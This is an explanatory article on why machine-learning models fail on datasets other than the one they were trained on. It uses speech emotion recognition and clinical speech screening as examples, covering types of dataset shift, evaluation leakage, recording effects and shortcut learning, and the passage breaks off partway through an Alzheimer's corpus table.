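# Why machine-learning models trained on one dataset fail on another

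## What does it mean for a model to fail on another dataset?

Developers usually train a machine-learning model on some examples from a collection and test it on others from the same collection. The model often does worse on examples of the same task that other people collected with different subjects, equipment or rules for assigning the right answers. Such failures occur with images, medical records and text. Researchers have studied them at length in speech emotion recognition, the task of predicting which emotion listeners hear in a recorded voice.

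Suppose a company wants its automatic telephone service to detect when a customer is getting angry and transfer the call to a human, a use described in *Desperately Seeking Emotions* by Batliner, Fischer and colleagues. Its developers train a classifier on RAVDESS, a public dataset described in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018). The dataset's 24 actors spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotional states in a professional studio in Toronto. The developers train on 19 actors and test on the other five, the split used in *A cross-corpus study on speech emotion recognition* (2022). This test is speaker-independent because no test voice occurs in the training data. But the five test actors recorded the same two sentences in the same studio, following the same instructions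 as the other 19.

Speech in real emergency calls differs from the acted speech in RAVDESS. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers, 2021) used 440 emergency calls from 485 speakers. The most frequent emotions were fear, anger and positive emotions such as relief, which has no category in RAVDESS. *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) had already warned that recognition gets significantly worse when models built on acted speech are used in real applications.

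A developer who sees only the studio score will therefore expect too much of the product. Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues (2015) thought that most studies overestimated performance, partly because they used acted speech. The people whose voices the software assesses suffer from its errors, and EU lawmakers addressed this in the AI Act, the union's main law on artificial intelligence. In recital 44, they list "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the key shortcomings of emotion recognition systems. The recital gives the reasons for prohibiting such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses.

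### What an ordinary test score assumes

Most machine learning assumes that the training examples and the examples the model will later be used on are independent draws from the same probability distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) call this the fundamental assumption of the field in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Developers make it roughly true when they set aside a random part of a dataset for testing. The test score then estimates how well the model will do on new examples from that distribution, but doesn't guarantee similar performance on any other.

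A corpus is a dataset of recordings that one team collected and labelled under one protocol, and a domain is the probability distribution behind a dataset. A model learns from a source dataset and must work on a different one, called the target. In a cross-corpus test, researchers train a model on one corpus and test it on another, deliberately dropping the assumption that the training and test data share a distribution.

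### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, here a clip of speech, and y its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of clip and label, and it splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x | y)

The first line corresponds to drawing a clip and then finding the probability of each label for it, and the second to drawing a label and then a clip with that label. Two datasets differ in distribution when their joint distributions differ, and researchers classify the differences by which factor changes.

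Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same: some emotions become rarer or more common, but each sounds as it did before. Take a corpus with two labels, angry and calm, and one feature, loudness. Let 80% of angry clips and 20% of calm clips be loud. If half of 1,000 clips are angry, 400 of the angry clips and 100 of the calm ones are loud, so a loud clip is angry with probability 400/500, or 0.80. Now let only a tenth of the clips be angry, as might happen on a telephone line. Then 80 angry clips and 180 calm clips are loud, and the probability falls to 80/260, or 0.31. In general, with a share π of angry clips,

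P(angry | loud) = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)).

A model that learned the figure 0.80 from the first corpus would send many calm customers to the human operator, even though angry people are as loud as before.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The actors in RAVDESS were between 21 and 33 years old, so a corpus with speakers in their seventies contains kinds of voices that RAVDESS lacks. If listeners would give any particular clip the same label in either corpus, only P(x) has changed. A model can still fail on the new corpus because it learned P(y | x) from a finite sample. As González and colleagues point out, it may have fitted poorly in regions of the input space that the training data hardly covered, and the new corpus may contain many examples from those regions.

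Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes because the label means something different in each dataset. Suppose two teams ask listeners to rate how activated a speaker sounds on a scale from 1 to 7. One team labels a clip "high arousal" if its average rating is above 4, while the other requires an average above 5. A clip that averages 4.5 is then "high arousal" in the first corpus but not in the second, and no model can label it correctly in both without knowing which corpus it belongs to.

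Definitions of concept shift vary. For the loud clips, the probability of a label given the input also changed, from 0.80 to 0.31, even though "angry" and "calm" kept their meanings. González and colleagues distinguish such cases from concept shift by requiring that P(x | y) change as well under concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift more narrowly, as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same.

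Real pairs of corpora seldom fit one definition. Anger includes both shouting and cold, controlled hostility. If actors mostly shout and callers mostly hold back, then P(x | angry) differs between the two datasets, and label shift doesn't describe the difference even if the share of angry clips also changed. If hot and cold anger had separate labels, the same change could count as label shift. Shifts also combine. In *factorizable joint shift*, the ratio of target to source probability is the product of one factor that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) proves that any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form.

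The kinds of shift are hard to tell apart without target labels. In the example above, the share of loud clips falls from 50% in the first corpus to 26% on the telephone line. A developer with unlabelled calls can measure that fall but cannot determine its cause. If the cause is label shift, 10% of the callers are angry. If it is covariate shift, loud clips are still angry with probability 0.80 and quiet ones with probability 0.20, so the angry share is 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.20, or about 36%. Both explanations fit the recordings. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. The developer also needs to know something about how the calls came about.

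### Speech emotion recognition

The input to a speech emotion model is usually a single turn of speech, a few seconds long. Older systems measure acoustic features such as pitch and energy and feed them to a classifier. Newer ones often feed the raw audio to a large network already trained on other speech, and some also use a transcript.

The output takes one of two forms. A category model picks a label from a list such as anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. An attribute model predicts numbers for valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how activated the person is) and sometimes dominance (from weak to strong). Numbers preserve differences that a category hides, such as the difference in arousal between hot and cold anger. Neither kind of model has access to what the speaker felt. *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild* (2018) notes that the speaker's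 true emotional state is typically unavailable, so "emotion recognition" means predicting a substitute for it. In most of the corpora below, the substitute is the judgement of several listeners.

Corpora also differ in how researchers obtained the emotional speech. With actors, researchers can record every speaker saying the same sentence in every emotion, in equal numbers and without background noise. But people reading isolated sentences tend to produce exaggerated, typical displays. In *MSP-IMPROV*, Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017) defend the use of actors. They attribute the unnatural results mainly to the way researchers elicit emotion, and argue that actors who improvise with a partner come closer to ordinary speech.

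Recordings of natural speech are also biased, because the setting limits which emotions occur. One German corpus comes from a television programme on which couples discussed their problems, and it is skewed towards negative emotions. Replacing acted speech with natural speech can therefore reduce one difference from the target data but introduce label shift.

Five English-language corpora recur in the experiments:

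- IEMOCAP has about twelve hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between ten actors, with both category and attribute labels.
- MSP-IMPROV has about nine hours from twelve theatre students, who improvised scenes in pairs and worked fixed sentences into them, with four target emotions.
- MSP-Podcast, which Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) present in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*, has 409 hours of spontaneous speech from more than 3,641 podcast speakers. At least five listeners rated each turn, by category and on scales from 1 to 7.
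- RAVDESS, the studio corpus of the opening example, has 24 professional actors, two sentences and eight emotional states.
- CREMA-D has 7,442 clips of 91 actors aged 20 to 74, who spoke twelve sentences in six emotions, according to Cao, Cooper and colleagues, in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*.

MSP-Podcast is far larger than the others; *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes it as the largest speech emotion dataset that its authors know of. Because conversation tends to be unemotional, the designers of MSP-Podcast used existing emotion models to search millions of speaking turns for expressive ones. As a result, listeners labelled only 28% of the turns neutral. This makes the corpus more useful for training, but its proportions of emotions are partly the designers' choice and may not match those in any application.

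Unequal proportions also affect the choice of score. If nine calls in ten are calm and the rest are angry, a program that always answers "calm" is 90% accurate but never finds an angry customer. Researchers therefore often report unweighted average recall (UAR), which is the share of each class's examples that the model recognises, averaged across classes with equal weight. The program that always answers "calm" recognises all the calm calls and none of the angry ones, so its UAR is 50%. With K classes, any program that ignores its input has an expected UAR of 1/K, whatever the mix of classes. That is 50% for two classes, 25% for four and 12.5% for the eight states in RAVDESS. A UAR of 40% is therefore below chance with two classes but well above chance with eight.

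Pure label shift leaves the UAR of a fixed model unchanged, because recall within a class depends only on P(x | y). For example, the rule that calls every loud clip angry and every quiet clip calm recognises 80% of each class whether half or a tenth of the clips are angry. If UAR drops on a new corpus with the same classes, by more than chance variation would explain, something besides the class proportions must have changed. A steady UAR can still hide a practical failure. On the telephone line, where a tenth of the clips are angry, the rule keeps its 80% UAR, but 69% of its alarms are false, compared with 20% in the balanced corpus.

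### What a remedy may use from the target

The telephone company's options depend on what data it has from its own callers. If it has none because the service has not yet opened, it needs domain generalisation, which means training for targets from which no data is available. Researchers usually imitate this situation with a leave-one-corpus-out test, in which they train on all their corpora but one and test on the one left out.

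Once the service is running, it collects unlabelled recordings at little cost. Domain adaptation uses such target data during training to improve accuracy on the target. It usually combines labelled source clips with unlabelled target clips, so it is subject to the ambiguity described above, where the same recordings were compatible with either 10% or 36% of callers being angry.

The company could also pay listeners to label some of the calls and then fine-tune the existing model, which means continuing to train it, on those calls. Some authors count this as a supervised form of domain adaptation. The labels cost money, but they provide direct evidence about P(y | x) in the target, which unlabelled recordings cannot. A fair comparison between methods has to account for this, because a model trained on 200 labelled calls has an easier task than one trained without any of the company's calls.

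## How much accuracy do speech emotion models lose on a new corpus?

The measured loss in accuracy depends on which test researchers use. Speech emotion researchers have four main tests, which differ in how much of the test material is new to the model.

In a random split, researchers shuffle the clips of one corpus and set some aside for testing. Clips of the same actor then end up in both the training and test sets, and in a corpus like RAVDESS, the same two sentences do too. The model can score well by learning how these actors sound when they are angry or sad, even if what it learns doesn't apply to anyone else.

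A speaker-independent test uses only speakers who weren't in the training data. With a small corpus, researchers usually train on all speakers but one, test on the remaining speaker and repeat for each speaker. But the recording conditions, language and types of emotion stay the same, so even this test gives little insight into how well a model generalises, according to *Cross-Corpus acoustic emotion recognition* (2010). Some corpora don't allow a speaker-independent test. *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets standard splits for 32 emotion corpora, but lets the same speakers appear in both training and test sets where a corpus has fewer than four speakers or an uneven mix of emotions across them.

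A cross-corpus test changes the speakers, rooms, microphones and labelling procedure together. This is closer to what the telephone company faces, but you can't tell from a low score which change caused the errors. The score also depends on which two corpora are used and which of them the model is trained on. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) built a classifier on a pretrained speech model. It reached 79% accuracy on EMO-DB, a German acted corpus, after training on CREMA-D, but only 55% when trained on EMO-DB and tested on CREMA-D.

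In a leave-one-corpus-out test, researchers train a model on all but one corpus in a collection, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every corpus, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky pairing. The Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory reported such a test in 2025, on four corpora, for a method that combines audio, video and text. The test is stricter than one on a single pair of corpora because the model has to work on every corpus, but it isn't always harder, since the model also trains on more varied data. It doesn't show how the model would do on a kind of speech that the whole collection lacks. If researchers choose the model's settings using scores on the left-out corpus, that corpus is no longer unseen.

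### The loss inside a single corpus

Papers on small acted corpora routinely report accuracies above 90%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much of that accuracy remains when the test speakers are new. They took seven model configurations from five papers and ran each on three acted corpora: RAVDESS, EMO-DB (535 clips from ten speakers) and SAVEE (480 clips from four British men).

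They trained and tested every pair under two conditions. The control condition follows common practice by splitting the data randomly, with the same speakers in the training, validation and test data, and by using whatever data augmentation the original paper used. (Developers use validation data to decide when to stop training.) In the strict condition, no test speaker appears in the training or validation data, and all normalisation statistics come only from the training data. The architecture, input features and training settings are the same in both conditions.

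Accuracy fell in all 21 pairs, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. Four of the results show how much the losses vary:

| Model | Corpus | Accuracy, shared speakers (%) | Accuracy, new speakers (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder with a small classifier | EMO-DB | 96.8 | 89.9 | 6.9 |
| Vision transformer applied to spectrograms | EMO-DB | 61.7 | 53.4 | 8.3 |
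| Convolutional network | EMO-DB | 92.5 | 54.9 | 37.6 |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE | 88.1 | 25.0 | 63.1 |

These losses all occur within a single corpus, where the new speakers' speech was recorded with the same set-up as the others' and labelled by the same procedure. The drop from a random-split score to a cross-corpus score therefore combines two losses, one from new voices and one from everything else that changed.

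Part of the drop in accuracy comes from how researchers prepare the data rather than from new voices. Data augmentation adds altered copies of clips to a training set, for example with added noise, a shifted pitch or a stretched duration. If researchers make the copies before splitting the data, a clip can land in the training set and its pitch-shifted copy in the test set. The model then only has to recognise a recording it has already learned. In the strict condition, Baah-Mensah and Owusu augmented only the training clips and tested on the original recordings.

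Four of the seven configurations used this kind of augmentation, and they lost 29 to 63 points. The other three lost 7 to 31. The configurations also differ in other ways, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference. For the four augmented configurations, the strict test removes the familiar voices and the near-copies together, and the audit never removes only one of them. Its "speaker memorization" figures for these four therefore include the effect of the near-copies, and the size of that effect is unknown.

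Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far when they attribute most of the published performance on acted corpora to speaker recognition rather than emotion recognition. The actors in these corpora each recorded every emotion, so knowing who is speaking reveals little about which emotion it is. A model with a high control score must have learned something about how emotions sound, though perhaps separately for each actor. The SAVEE results also reflect the small number of training voices, which is at most three when one of the four speakers is held out. More speakers don't remove the problem, however. On EARS, a corpus of 107 speakers that the audit used as an extra check, the one model tested fell from 80% to 50%.

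A small loss can also mean that a model learned little from its training data, which is called underfitting. The vision transformer in the table lost only 8.3 points on EMO-DB, but it started from 61.7%. With new speakers it did slightly worse than the convolutional network, which lost 37.6 points. The wav2vec 2.0 model had a similarly small loss but still recognised nine clips in ten.

### The loss between corpora

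Before Schuller and colleagues published *Cross-Corpus acoustic emotion recognition* in 2010, very few researchers had trained an emotion model on one corpus and tested it on a different one. Schuller and colleagues used six corpora in three languages. EMO-DB, the Danish corpus DES and the English corpus eNTERFACE contain acted or deliberately induced emotion. SmartKom contains spontaneous, often noisy speech from Germans using a computer system. The researchers used SUSAS, which contains speech under stress, and AVIC, which contains spontaneous conversation, only for training because these two shared too few emotions with the other four.

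The researchers measured 37 acoustic properties of each turn, such as pitch and energy, and how each property changed over time. They summarised each of these 74 curves with 19 statistics, which gave 1,406 numbers per turn, and fed them to a support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. They trained some models on one corpus and others on two or three combined, covering 23 combinations of training and test data.

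Since the corpora had different lists of emotions, a model could be fairly tested only on the emotions that its training and test data shared. The team tested every possible selection of two to six shared emotions, which took 409 experiments. They ran another 46 on distinguishing high from low arousal and positive from negative valence. Running all 455 experiments with each of four ways of normalising the features produced 1,820 results.

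Performance fell sharply compared with tests within one corpus, but the drop varied between corpora. On DES and EMO-DB, average UAR stayed well above chance, and the easiest two-class tasks had error rates of about 20%. Results were lower on eNTERFACE and only slightly above chance overall on SmartKom. The models recognised a few groups of emotions in SmartKom better than the rest, but still not well enough for practical use. Unlike the acted corpora, SmartKom contains spontaneous speech. Its annotators also did not rely on the voice alone, so some labels may describe emotions that can't be heard.

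The study's most practical finding concerned normalisation. People differ in their usual pitch and loudness, and speaker normalisation removes those differences by rescaling each feature x with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that feature over all of the speaker's recordings:

z = (x − μ) / σ

With speaker normalisation, a naturally loud person counts as loud only when speaking more loudly than usual. The researchers compared the methods by how far each one fell short of the best result across all the experiments, with zero meaning that it was always the best. For UAR, the average distance was 0.36 with speaker normalisation, 0.82 when they normalised each corpus as a whole and 0.98 without normalisation. Normalising by speaker and then by corpus gave 0.40, which was no better than speaker normalisation alone. These figures rank the methods but don't measure how many points of UAR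 each one gains.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu count speaker normalisation as a leak when the statistics come from test speakers. The wav2vec 2.0 paper in their audit reported 84.3% on RAVDESS with speaker normalisation and 75.7% without it, both on new speakers. The method uses no emotion labels, so it is legitimate where a developer can collect unlabelled speech from each person beforehand. The telephone company often can't, because a first-time caller has no earlier recordings. Normalisation also works best when each speaker's recordings contain a similar mix of emotions, as they do in acted corpora. If a caller is angry throughout, the anger becomes part of that caller's average and normalisation hides it.

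Newer models have not removed the loss. In *SETEAB* (September 2026), Vo, Hoang and Do presented a small network designed partly to generalise better across corpora. They followed the EmoBox procedure, which uses four English corpora: IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, SAVEE and MELD (television dialogue). They trained on each corpus and tested on each of the others, giving 12 pairs. Every test set has 240 clips, 60 each for anger, happiness, neutral speech and sadness, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

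SETEAB averaged 37.5% accuracy, the best of the four models that Vo and colleagues compared. The others averaged between 27.7% and 34.3%. Across individual pairs of training and test corpora, accuracy ranged from 27.1% (trained on RAVDESS, tested on MELD) to 48.3% (trained on IEMOCAP, tested on RAVDESS). The lowest is 65 correct answers out of 240, when guessing would give about 60. Far larger pretrained models do better on the same test sets. Ma and colleagues' results for one of them average about 47%.

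The test clips were probably easier than typical ones, too. Ma and colleagues kept only clips whose original label matched another emotion model's prediction. They wanted to remove labelling mistakes, but the filter probably also removed ambiguous speech.

*Cross-Corpus Validation of Speech Emotion Recognition in Urdu using Domain-Knowledge Acoustic Features* (Talpur, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller drop across three Urdu corpora. It reduces the task to two classes, one for happy or neutral speech and the other for angry or sad speech. The abstract reports that within-corpus UAR exceeded cross-corpus UAR by up to 13 points. That was the largest drop in 12 comparisons, from 64.8% to 51.8% for a classifier on 400 clips. UAR fell in 11 of the comparisons, by less than four points in eight of them, and rose in one.

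In the Urdu experiment, Talpur and colleagues trained on two corpora plus the training portion of the third, then tested on the rest of the third. Training therefore included labelled examples from the target corpus, so this was not a cross-corpus test in the usual sense. It was closer to a test of adding two other corpora to the target's own training data, which slightly lowered the score in most cases. They also describe an earlier experiment that kept the target out of training. In that experiment, a model trained on German, English and Italian speech distinguished high from low arousal in Urdu talk shows with 71% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a model trained on Urdu.

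### Why the drops cannot be compared directly

A drop in points also depends on the number of classes, their proportions and the difficulty of the corpus, so these results don't show that Urdu models generally lose 13 points and convolutional networks 63.

The chance level depends on the number of classes, which ranges from four to eight across the four English corpora in *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for speech language models. The choice of classes also affects how hard they are to tell apart. In the audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, the same type of recurrent network lost 19.1 points on EMO-DB when distinguishing all seven emotions, but 6.9 when they restricted the task to anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech.

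Plain accuracy depends on the class proportions in a corpus. In SmartKom, 2,196 of the 2,775 turns are neutral, so always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 79%. A model that Ma and colleagues tested on MELD had an accuracy of 45% but an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 20%. The difference between one paper's accuracy within a corpus and another paper's UAR across corpora therefore does not measure generalisation.

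Some corpora are also harder than others, even when the training and test data come from the same corpus. In *EmoTale*, Hjuler, Skat-Rørdam and colleagues (2025) used the same acoustic features and type of classifier on several corpora, always testing on speakers left out of training. UAR was 79.0% on EMO-DB but 48.5% on DES, even though DES has only five emotions to tell apart and EMO-DB has seven. One likely reason is that EMO-DB includes only recordings whose emotion more than 80% of listeners recognised. Listeners to DES identified the emotion correctly only 67.3% of the time, and some of its recordings are a single word.

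A model can even score higher on a new corpus than on its own if the new corpus is easier. Models that Hjuler and colleagues trained on DES or on EmoTale, their own Danish corpus, scored higher on EMO-DB, an easier test, than on new speakers from the corpus they were trained on. Comparing a model's scores on the source and target corpora shows how misleading the original test score was. To measure how much accuracy is lost by training on a different corpus, a developer should instead compare the model with one trained and tested on the target corpus.

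With that second comparison, a simple correction accounts for chance and for the difficulty of the target. Let A be the UAR of a model trained on other corpora, W the UAR of the same kind of model trained and tested within the target corpus, and c the chance level. The share of the achievable improvement over guessing that survives is

(A − c) / (W − c).

Two of the drops above look almost the same in points. The largest Urdu loss was 13.0 points, from 64.84% to 51.82%. SETEAB scored 58.94% when trained within IEMOCAP and 47.08% when trained on MELD and tested on IEMOCAP, a loss of 11.9 points. But the Urdu task has two classes and the IEMOCAP task has four:

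Urdu: (51.82 − 50) / (64.84 − 50) = 1.82 / 14.84 = 0.12

IEMOCAP: (47.08 − 25) / (58.94 − 25) = 22.08 / 33.94 = 0.65

On a new corpus, the Urdu classifier kept 12% of its advantage over guessing, and SETEAB kept 65%. The two figures use equivalent measures because the IEMOCAP test set has equal numbers of each emotion, which makes accuracy equal to unweighted average recall (UAR).

Subtracting chance doesn't account for differences between test sets. SETEAB's within-corpus score comes from the whole of IEMOCAP, while its cross-corpus score comes from the 240 filtered clips, so the 65% figure is probably too favourable. On MELD, the same mismatch makes training on another corpus appear to work better than training on MELD itself. SETEAB reaches a UAR of 23.0% when trained and tested within MELD on seven emotions, but 35.0% when trained on IEMOCAP and tested on the filtered MELD clips with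 four emotions. The IEMOCAP-trained model still scores higher after chance is subtracted.

The 65% is also uncertain because of sampling error. With 240 clips, a score near 47% has a margin of error of about six points, so the 65% could plausibly be anything from 46% to 84%. The choice of training corpus makes an even larger difference. SETEAB kept 37% of its advantage over guessing on IEMOCAP when Vo and colleagues trained it on RAVDESS instead of MELD, and 16% when they trained it on SAVEE.

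## Which differences between recordings mislead a model?

A cross-corpus test changes many things at once, so to isolate the effect of the equipment, researchers record the same speech in several ways. In *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025) played the voices of 24 people through a dummy head with a loudspeaker in its mouth. They recorded the sound with a laboratory microphone, two smartphones and two tablets, in a quiet booth and then with background noise from three clinic rooms.

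Some measurements changed much more than others. Spectral tilt, which compares the energy below and above 4,000 Hz, depended heavily on the device but hardly at all on the noise. Every microphone amplifies some frequencies more than others, and one that boosts high frequencies shifts the tilt of every voice it records. A measure of how regularly the voice vibrates fell as background noise rose. Pitch was mostly stable. On the two test sentences, values from the phones and tablets had average correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 with those from the laboratory microphone. But when the software used a second method of calculating pitch, the correlation on one of the sentences was only 0.25.

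Phones also compress sound with a codec, a program that shrinks audio by discarding detail. Özel (2025), in *Acoustic Changes in Voicemail Transmission Induced by Mobile Phones*, recorded 45 healthy men holding a vowel, simultaneously through a microphone and as a WhatsApp voice message. Average pitch barely changed, from 126.7 Hz in the microphone recordings to 126.5 Hz in the messages. But shimmer, the variation in strength from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, rose from 2.64% to 6.19%, above the 3% limit for a healthy voice. The comparison doesn't separate the codec's effect from that of the phone's own microphone. Compression can also help. In *AffectCodec* (2026), emotion recognition on the MSP-IMPROV dataset was more accurate after a neural codec had processed the speech, perhaps because the codec removed differences between recordings.

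The sampling rate limits which frequencies a file can contain. A recording with 8,000 samples per second, the traditional telephone rate, can't represent anything above 4,000 Hz, so it lacks the entire upper band that Awan and colleagues used to measure tilt. Converting the file to a higher rate doesn't restore that band.

Rooms add echoes, which overlap with the speech and resemble it. In *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), two speaker recognition systems handled echoes worse than the other distortions tested. One system still worked with echoes from an office and a lecture room, while the other failed once echoes took more than a quarter of a second to fade.

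Features also vary with the speaker and the language. Women have higher voices than men on average, and people's pitch tends to rise when they are excited, so a model trained mostly on men may label a calm woman as excited. If speech rate is measured in written characters per second, each character is a whole syllable in Mandarin but a single letter in English.

### From a quiet recording to a missed angry caller

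Suppose the telephone company's model uses only loudness. In its training corpus, calm clips average −30 decibels (dB) and angry clips −20 dB, and loudness in each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 dB. With equal numbers of each, the best cut-off is −25 dB, and the model labels 84% of each class correctly.

If callers hold the phone twice as far from their mouths as the actors held the microphone, the sound pressure halves in open air, and the level drops by 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 dB. Angry clips now average −26 dB, just below the cut-off, and calm clips −36 dB. The model recognises 99% of calm callers but only 42% of angry ones, even though they are just as angry and a listener would hear it. Its UAR falls from 84% to 70%.

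The change from the training corpus to the phone line is covariate shift if the input is the whole clip, because a given clip keeps its label. But the model receives only the clip's loudness, and a clip at −26 dB is angry with probability 0.40 in the training corpus and 0.88 on the phone line. Reducing a recording to a few features can therefore turn covariate shift into a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label given those features.

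Subtracting each corpus's average level would fix this example if both corpora contained the same share of angry clips. This helps explain why normalisation improved the results of Schuller and colleagues in 2010. In the experiment by Awan and colleagues, most measurements from phones and tablets had correlations above 0.9 with the laboratory values, so each device mostly shifted or rescaled all voices alike. But real callers use thousands of different phones, so no single correction fits them all. Setting every clip to the same volume would remove the effect of distance, but it would also remove the difference in loudness between angry and calm speech.

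### Noise in emotion recognition

Added noise is the easiest mismatch to test because researchers can mix it into an existing test set and keep the labels. They state the strength of the speech relative to the noise as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is 0 dB when the two are equally powerful.

In *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), Tiwari, Chakraborty and Kopparapu trained a classifier to distinguish high from low arousal, using 88 acoustic features from clean IEMOCAP recordings. Its F1 score on clean IEMOCAP speech was 77.7. (F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) The score fell to between 50.8 and 52.8 with noise from homes, offices, buses and streets, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB, and to 56.8 on clean speech from EMO-DB and RAVDESS. Noise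 alone lowered the score more than a change of corpus did. Having the same speakers in the training and test data, the effect that Baah-Mensah and Owusu measured, may have inflated the clean IEMOCAP score, because the researchers describe only an 80/20 split and no separation of speakers.

A large pretrained model lost much less. In *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) trained 43 models on MSP-Podcast and added city noise to the test clips at 0 dB. The best model's UAR on four emotions fell from 60.9% to 54.6%, so it kept 82% of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

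Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report almost no correlation between a model's robustness to noise and its age or size. But ten of the 43 models scored exactly at chance on clean speech. Most of these were newer designs, and the researchers suspect unsuitable training settings. Noise cannot worsen the performance of a model that never learned the task, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well newer models handle noise when their training succeeds.

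Strong noise can also change which emotion people hear. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) distinguishes noise that changes listeners' perception from noise that doesn't. Only errors on the second kind clearly count against a model, and a test at 0 dB that keeps the original labels may include both kinds of noise.

### Why training produces shortcuts

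In the loudness example, the model used a sensible feature whose values shifted. A model can also learn a feature that has nothing to do with emotion. Training adjusts a model f to minimise its average error on n labelled examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong each prediction is. Any feature that predicts the label in the training data can lower this average, whether it comes from the voice or the equipment.

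Suppose the telephone company trains a model on equal numbers of calls from its complaints line and its sales line, which use different codecs. Ninety per cent of the complaints calls are angry, compared with 10% of the sales calls. As before, 80% of angry calls and 20% of calm ones are loud, on either line. A model that judges by loudness alone is right 80% of the time, while one that judges by the codec alone is right 90% of the time.

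Using loudness as well as the codec doesn't improve the predictions, because the codec outweighs loudness in every case. A loud clip multiplies the odds of anger by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while the sales codec multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The odds of anger in a loud sales call are therefore 4/9, a probability of 31%, so the most accurate prediction is "calm". If the company later moves all its calls to the sales codec, the model will label every caller calm, and its UAR will be 50%. A held-out test on the original calls would have shown 90% accuracy, even with new speakers.

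*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of this problem, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the training distribution but fail on data from elsewhere. In its demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when they changed. Shape would have worked equally well on the training images, but nothing in them favoured it over position.

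Geirhos and colleagues add two reasons why networks learn such rules. Once a simple predictor works, further learning barely reduces the usual loss, and the usual training algorithm tends to find simple functions. The network's design matters too. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. More data rarely removes shortcuts, because a larger dataset collected in the same way contains the same coincidences.

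### Diagnoses from silence

In medical speech corpora, researchers can test directly for shortcuts in the recording by deleting the speech and checking whether a model still predicts the diagnosis.

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a wav2vec 2.0 model on only the silent parts of the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture in English. The model identified which speakers had the disease with 98.9% accuracy. After the researchers reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on the full recordings. The same processing barely changed accuracy on a Mandarin corpus, from 81% to 80.7%, so the processing probably removed a flaw in the Pitt recordings rather than signs of the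 disease.

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) repeated the test on five other clinical corpora and concluded that models often do as well with silence as with full recordings, though the results vary between corpora. On UCLASS, a corpus of people who stutter, models identified the recording site from silence with an F1 score of up to 0.89. On a smartphone corpus of people with and without Parkinson's disease, models scored 0.52 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings with the largest set of acoustic features, so the speech mattered there.

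On the depression corpus, models using the same features scored 0.67 from silence and 0.66 from full recordings. But 76% of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a test set with that mix, so the similar scores may only mean that neither model learned anything. Models using silence did particularly well on TORGO, a corpus of disordered speech, but its test set contains about three speakers.

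### Alzheimer's screening across four corpora

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, asked whether signs of cognitive decline carry over to corpora that a model has never seen. They used 1,561 recordings of 663 speakers, each either healthy or "at risk", a label that covers Alzheimer's disease and milder impairments. The corpora differ in language and task:

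| Corpus | Language | Task | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin | Picture description, fluency test and conversation | 116 |
| Pitt | English | Picture description | 291 |
| TAUKADIAL (Mandarin part) | Mandarin | Connected speech in clinical assessments | 169 |
| Chou | Mandarin | Picture description | 87 |

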